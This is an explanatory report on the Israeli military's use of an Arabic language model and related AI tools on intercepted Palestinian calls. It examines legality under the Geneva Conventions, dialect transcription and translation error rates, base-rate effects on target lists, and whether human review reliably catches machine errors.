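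These purchases weaken the claim that the army needed to train a model on private conversations, but they don't disprove it. An officer can give GPT-4 a transcript and ask questions about it, which uses one person's call and doesn't train a model. If that worked well enough on Arabic dialects, the army had a less intrusive option. Sayedoff said it did not, but the army has published no comparison, so outsiders can't check. Even if the army did need a better model, it could have paid volunteers to record conversations, or removed names and intimate calls from the training text. It has not said whether it tried either.

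### Using the recordings and the answers against people

The most detailed testimony about what the unit does with private information dates from September 2014, when 43 veterans and reservists of Unit 8200 wrote to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the heads of the army, refusing to take part in actions against Palestinians. They said they had listened to the calls of people uninvolved in violence to learn about their health, infidelities, sexual orientation and money troubles, according to The Forward's *Behind the uproar over Israeli reservists*. Israeli agents then used this information to blackmail people into becoming informants for the Shin Bet. The Independent's *Ex-Israeli intelligence unit refuse 'to harm innocent Palestinians'* quotes one reservist as saying that finding an innocent person whom the unit could squeeze for information was "like striking gold". Another recalled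 commanders playing intercepted phone sex to entertain the troops.

Reuters reported that the military dismissed the letter as a publicity stunt by a small minority. Forty-three people are a tiny part of the unit, and they testified anonymously, but they described work they had done themselves, and the military did not address what they described. The letter does not show that the unit still blackmails people, or that it would use a chatbot to do so. More recent support comes from the August 2025 investigation. According to Arab News's summary, the military used calls stored in Azure to blackmail people, detain them or justify killings afterwards.

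The law is clearer on coercion than on training the model. Article 31 of the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids physical or moral coercion to obtain information from civilians, and threatening to reveal someone's homosexuality or illness is moral coercion. No security need makes it lawful. If an officer asked the model who in a village was secretly ill and in debt, and used the answer to threaten them into giving information, that would be unlawful even if the unit had collected the calls legally.

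Arrests are more complicated, because an occupier may lawfully arrest people. The smaller language models already used in the West Bank look for angry or "troublemaking" talk. They had a simpler forerunner called "noisy message", which is reportedly still in use. According to Fathallah, the unit developed it after 2015, and it scans text messages between Palestinians in the West Bank for suspicious words and rates each message by how dangerous it seems. An officer with years of someone's conversations to search will nearly always find something. An intelligence source said of the stored calls that when the army needs to arrest someone and lacks a good enough reason, "that's where they find the excuse".

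A remark of that kind is enough to imprison someone under administrative detention. Under Military Order 1651, a commander in the West Bank may detain a person for up to six months on reasonable grounds to believe that security requires it, and may renew the order repeatedly. A military judge reviews the order but can consider intelligence that neither the detainee nor their lawyer may see. The commander does not have to prove a crime, because the order concerns what the person might do in the future.

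Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint break a man's car window, and he tells his cousin on the phone that they "will pay for this", meaning that he will send them the bill. To convict him of a crime, a prosecutor would have to name the offence and produce evidence that he could contest, but a commander can detain him by showing a judge the transcript in private, with an assessment that he is dangerous. The man never gets to explain what he meant.

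Article 78 of the Geneva Convention permits internment without a criminal charge, which is Israel's best defence of the practice. But it requires imperative reasons of security, a regular procedure and a right of appeal. It treats internment as one of the most severe measures an occupier may take, so the reasons have to concern the particular person. A commander who wants 100 arrests a month has chosen the number before considering whether there are reasons to intern any particular person. Vague suspicion based on a keyword or an angry tone would not meet the standard either.

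The number of administrative detainees rose from 1,319 at the start of October 2023 to about 3,500 two years later, according to Israel Prison Service figures published by the Israeli rights group HaMoked. The later figure was roughly a third of the Palestinians whom Israel then held on security grounds. These figures do not measure how many detainees a language model helped to pick out. The army began mass arrests right after the attack of 7 October and would have filled its prisons without any new software. Because the detainees cannot see the intelligence against them, they cannot tell whether it came from an informant, a soldier who listened to a call or a program that mistranslated one. Usually only the intelligence staff who prepared the file and the judge who reads it can notice such a mistake.

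## How reliable such tools are, and whether people catch their errors

Nobody has published an accuracy figure for Unit 8200's chatbot. The only errors on record are those reported by the Israeli officers who described the model's origin to The New York Times in April 2025. They said the chatbot sometimes missed modern slang and English words written in Arabic letters, so officers who knew the dialects had to correct its work. It also sometimes returned photos of pipes instead of guns. They said it still sped up their research and analysis considerably.

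"Sometimes" could mean one answer in five or one in five hundred, so these remarks can't be used to estimate an error rate. They suggest that some errors are much easier to catch than others. Anyone can tell a pipe from a gun, but a missed slang word may not be apparent in a fluent Hebrew summary, and only someone who knows the dialect and checks the original call would find it.

### From a phone call to a wrong answer

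Suppose an officer asks a chatbot whether a man in Jenin has threatened anyone. To answer from stored calls, the software has to transcribe them, interpret the dialect, identify which ones concern the man and write a reply. A mistake at any step can produce a false accusation.

In Palestinian dialect, *biddi* means "I want" and *biddish* means "I don't want". If transcription software misses the last consonant on a bad line, a man who refused to take part in something appears to have volunteered.

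Even a perfect transcript of dialect can be misinterpreted. Friends say *yikhrib beitak* to tease or admire each other, but the phrase literally means "may your house be ruined", and a literal Hebrew translation would look like a threat.

An intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen the Israeli military make targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. In an example from the longer version of their Associated Press story, the software mistranslated an Arabic word that can mean either "transaction" or the grip on a rocket launcher's tube. The people checking the translation missed the error at first, but the officer happened to be there and caught it before people who had only talked about transactions could end up on target lists.

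A language model can also hallucinate, producing a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in its sources. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a set of 827 Arabic questions that tests for hallucination, distinguishes answers that contradict known facts from answers that the supplied material does not support. Unsupported answers are the bigger danger when a chatbot works from stored calls, because the model may add a meeting or a date that appears in none of them. In Alansari and Luqman's earlier work, names and numbers triggered hallucinations most often, and an intelligence officer's questions are largely about names and numbers. The error rates on *HalluScore* can't be applied to the army's chatbot, because the researchers deliberately kept many questions that models had already gotten wrong.

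Transcription software invents text too. According to *Zero-Shot Context-Aware ASR for Diverse Arabic Varieties* (2025), OpenAI's speech program Whisper often inserted stock phrases into Arabic transcripts, such as a request to subscribe to a channel. A reader would probably recognize that as an error. But Mednick and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged Whisper can also invent violent rhetoric, and an invented threat looks just like a real one. Nobody has reported that Unit 8200 uses Whisper.

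A tool can attach a true statement to the wrong person, since a son may use a phone registered to his father, and cousins often share a name. In the longer Associated Press story, the same officer described a spreadsheet titled "finals" attached to several people's profiles. It listed at least 1,000 high school students due to sit exams in one part of Gaza, and the system had treated them as potential militants. He said he caught that mistake as well.

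The IDF's other chatbot, Genie, provides references to the original records. These help an officer catch a hallucinated call, because the officer can see that no such call exists. They are much less useful when the call is real but the tool names the wrong speaker, because the officer finds the words exactly as quoted and becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

### How well software handles the dialect

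Researchers have tested speech recognition on Arabic dialects far more thoroughly than anyone outside the army could test the unit's own tools. They usually measure word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in a human transcript.

*Sada-ASR* (Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues, 2026) reports a company's comparison of its own product with eleven others on 120 hours of speech. The comparison did not include Palestinian Arabic, but the Syrian and Lebanese results are a reasonable guide because the dialects are closely related. *Arab Voices* (Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 freely available models on Palestinian speech. *ELYADATA & LIA at NADI 2025* (2025) describes a competition entry for which engineers trained a separate version of one model on each dialect. The next year's contest, described in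 *NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026), included dialect recordings that the organisers had degraded to imitate a very poor connection.

| Test | Word error, standard Arabic | Word error, dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Khaled and colleagues, two best systems | 5.6% and 7.0% | Syrian 20.2% and 20.0%; Lebanese 25.0% and 23.1% |
| Sullivan and colleagues, *Arab Voices*, best model | 10.2% | Palestinian 45.6% |
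| *ELYADATA & LIA at NADI 2025* | Not tested | Palestinian 27.4% |
| Sullivan and colleagues, *NADI 2026*, best team on degraded audio | Not tested | 43.2% across several dialects |

If software gets one word in five wrong and the errors fall at random, only about a quarter of six-word sentences will have no errors, so its output is a poor basis for deciding what someone meant.

The figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because dialects have no standard spelling and a test can count a word as wrong even though any Arabic speaker would recognise it. The best model in *Arab Voices* got 45.6% of Palestinian words wrong but only 15.8% of characters, which suggests that many of the wrong words were nearly right. The whole Levantine test, which included the Palestinian recordings, used less than an hour of audio, mostly from YouTube. Real intercepts could be harder to transcribe, because people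 on the phone mumble, interrupt each other and talk in noisy streets. But the degraded recordings in *NADI 2026* had worse sound than an ordinary phone line.

Training on the right dialect seems to help a lot. After the ELYADATA engineers gave a Meta model called SeamlessM4T extra training, it got 27.4% of Palestinian words wrong. Without that training, it got 50.6% wrong in *Arab Voices*. The two tests used different recordings, so the comparison is rough, but it supports the unit's belief that dialect data matters. Unit 8200 has far more Palestinian speech than any university, and its own transcription software may well beat all of these results.

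Language models have less trouble with dialect when it is written. In *Evaluating Jev on Arabic*, Elsafty, Deußer and colleagues (2026) gave several models 3,073 banking requests in both standard Arabic and Palestinian dialect and asked them to identify what each customer wanted. Google's Gemma-4-31B was right 75.9% of the time in standard Arabic and 71.5% in Palestinian. Jev, a model that chooses from fixed answers instead of writing text, fell from 74.9% to 66.9%. In *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), nineteen models, all free to download, also did substantially worse on school-exam questions in dialect, and telling them which dialect it was did not reliably help.

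Results for translation are more encouraging. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (Jon, Bondok and Bojar, 2026) found that most language models could translate written dialect, including Palestinian, into good English, even though many could not write the dialect. An intelligence agency mainly needs to translate from dialect. But the test sentences may have been in the models' training data, and they are tidy phrases like those in a tourist phrasebook. The study did not test translation into Hebrew.

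Together, the tests suggest that transcription is the weakest step and that training on intercepts could achieve only limited gains. In the banking test, Gemma got about 24% of requests wrong in standard Arabic and 29% in Palestinian, so handling the dialect as well as standard Arabic would have removed only around a sixth of its Palestinian errors. Dialect training also doesn't help establish who was using the phone.

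### Why a 1% error rate can produce mostly wrong names

How much an error rate matters depends heavily on how many people a tool examines. The following numbers are hypothetical and do not describe any Israeli system.

If 1,000 people in a population of 1,000,000 are real threats, a tool that finds 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 900 threats and 9,990 harmless people. A commander would receive 10,890 names, of which about 8% are threats, and the tool would miss the other 100 threats.

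An engineer could truthfully call this tool 99% accurate on harmless people, because it wrongly flags only one in a hundred of them. Yet more than nine in ten of the people on its list are harmless. An officer who confuses the two figures will trust the list far too much.

The same confusion arises with the best-known error rate in Israeli military AI, that of Lavender, a machine-learning system that reportedly rates Gaza residents by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. According to +972 Magazine, the army used Lavender to generate a "kill list" of tens of thousands of people, although it was known to have an error rate of 10%. The magazine's original 2024 investigation reported that intelligence staff got this figure by checking a sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had already marked, and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas.

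Lavender's 10% is therefore a share of the people flagged, while the 1% in the hypothetical is a share of all harmless people. In the hypothetical, the figure comparable to Lavender's 10% is about 92%, the share of flagged people who are harmless. To lower that to 10% while still finding 900 threats, the tool could wrongly flag only 100 of the 999,000 harmless people, or about one in ten thousand. Even a 10% error rate means thousands of wrongly marked people on a list of tens of thousands.

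In the same hypothetical, the tool would be useful if officers used it only on people they already suspected for independent reasons. If 200 out of 1,000 such people were threats, the tool, with the same error rates, would flag 180 people correctly and 8 wrongly, so about 96% of its flags would be right. Asking a chatbot about someone a reliable informant has named is therefore much safer than asking it to search a whole city for suspects. The joint investigation's sources described both uses.

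### Whether human review solves this

The IDF told news organisations in 2025 that its procedures keep intelligence accurate. According to Mednick and colleagues, it also says that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations. Such review could work in principle, but in the hypothetical, reviewers who rejected 90% of the false flags and kept every true one would still leave 999 harmless people on the list alongside 900 threats. They would have to reject about 99% of the false flags to match Lavender's reported error rate.

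If a reviewer spent half an hour checking each of the 10,890 names, the work would take 5,445 hours, or more than two and a half years for one person working full time. One source in the 2024 investigation said he spent 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, checking all the names would take about 60 hours. Sources also told +972 Magazine that human oversight was a "rubber stamp" and that soldiers treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision".

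A person's profile shows the time of an intercepted call and the names and numbers of those on it, but Mednick and colleagues found that listening to the audio or seeing a translated transcript takes an extra step. A reviewer in a hurry could easily skip that step and so be more likely to miss errors.

The documentary *NAZA* has since added more testimony. In *‘NAZA’*, an article about making their film, Abraham and Szor (2026) say that most of their 24 anonymous witnesses were intelligence officers and that the soldiers feared retaliation if named. In Al-Monitor's *In their words* (2026), an account by the news agency AFP, the witnesses describe how the military combined mass surveillance with AI to identify people for assassination.

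Abraham and Szor say they had already published some of the film's testimony in +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, so not all of it is new evidence, and a soldier in the film may also be one of the anonymous sources on Lavender. The directors also argue more broadly that the killing of civilians was deliberate. They quote an officer who knew that families were at home and approved the bombing anyway. If he is telling the truth, his case is weak evidence about whether people catch software errors, because he had the facts right.

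The IDF responded to the film *NAZA* with seven points on 1 October 2026 (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*). It said AI "has never independently selected targets to strike". According to the IDF, authorised intelligence officers identify targets, other professionals plan the strikes and operational commanders decide whether to carry them out. It described Lavender as a database that assists analysts, not a list of targets approved for attack. It also said that the interviewees had usually seen only the early intelligence stages of a longer process and were speculating about the rest.

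This fits what security officials had said two weeks earlier in Ben Kimon's Hebrew article on the film. They described two approvals, first by an intelligence officer and then by an operations commander, and said the rule applies even to the most advanced tools. The article also cites a New York Times report that the new technologies sometimes led to mistaken identifications and civilian deaths in Gaza.

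The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a process requires two human approvals but nobody looks hard at the evidence at either one, the IDF could correctly say that AI never selected a target independently, and the soldiers could correctly call the approval a rubber stamp.

The IDF is right that intelligence officers may not know how commanders weighed a strike. But it also says that these officers identify the targets, so they are well placed to describe how carefully anyone checked a machine's suggestion. A commander's later approval is a weak safeguard against mistaken identity if the commander sees only the file the intelligence staff prepared.

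Figures could do much to settle this. If reviewers had rejected, say, a third of Lavender's suggestions after reading the underlying material, the rubber-stamp description would be hard to defend. The IDF told Ben Kimon that its assessments after strikes had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents, so it presumably has some record of mistaken identifications. It has not published how many there were, or how often its officers overrule the software. Without those figures, the testimony gives good reason to doubt that review reliably catches errors, but it can't show how often review fails.

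### From bombing in Gaza to arrests in the West Bank

Lavender's 10% error rate can't be applied to the Arabic model. Lavender reportedly gives each person a rating, while a chatbot answers whatever an officer asks, so its accuracy would vary with the question. The review steps that officials described for strikes also may not apply to arrests.

Some differences favour the chatbot. It could quote the calls behind an answer, which gives a reviewer more to check than a score alone. An arrest also leaves more time for checking than an air strike, and soldiers can release someone they have arrested by mistake.

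Reviewers in the West Bank are likely to face similar pressure. A commander who wants 100 arrests a month has little reason to spend time ruling out names on a list. The commander may also be less able to do so than an intelligence officer working on Gaza. The chatbot's reported slang errors came to light because dialect experts reviewed its work, but West Bank commanders reportedly don't need Arabic to choose suspects from Hebrew translations. A commander who can't understand the original call can notice an odd translation but can't detect an error in one that makes sense.

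A chatbot may also be more persuasive than a rating. A reader shown a score of 80 out of 100 may ask what it is based on, whereas a paragraph saying that a man twice discussed an attack with his cousin seems to include its evidence, even if the software mistranscribed one call and attributed the other to the wrong man.

A useful check would be to have an Arabic speaker listen to the original call before seeing the chatbot's interpretation. Someone else would then have to confirm who was speaking. These steps would sacrifice some of the speed that officers value in the tool.

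Mistakes may also be hard to discover after an arrest, even if the detainee is eventually released. Administrative detainees can't see the evidence against them, so a mistranslation can go unnoticed and the detention order can expire without the engineers learning that their software was wrong.
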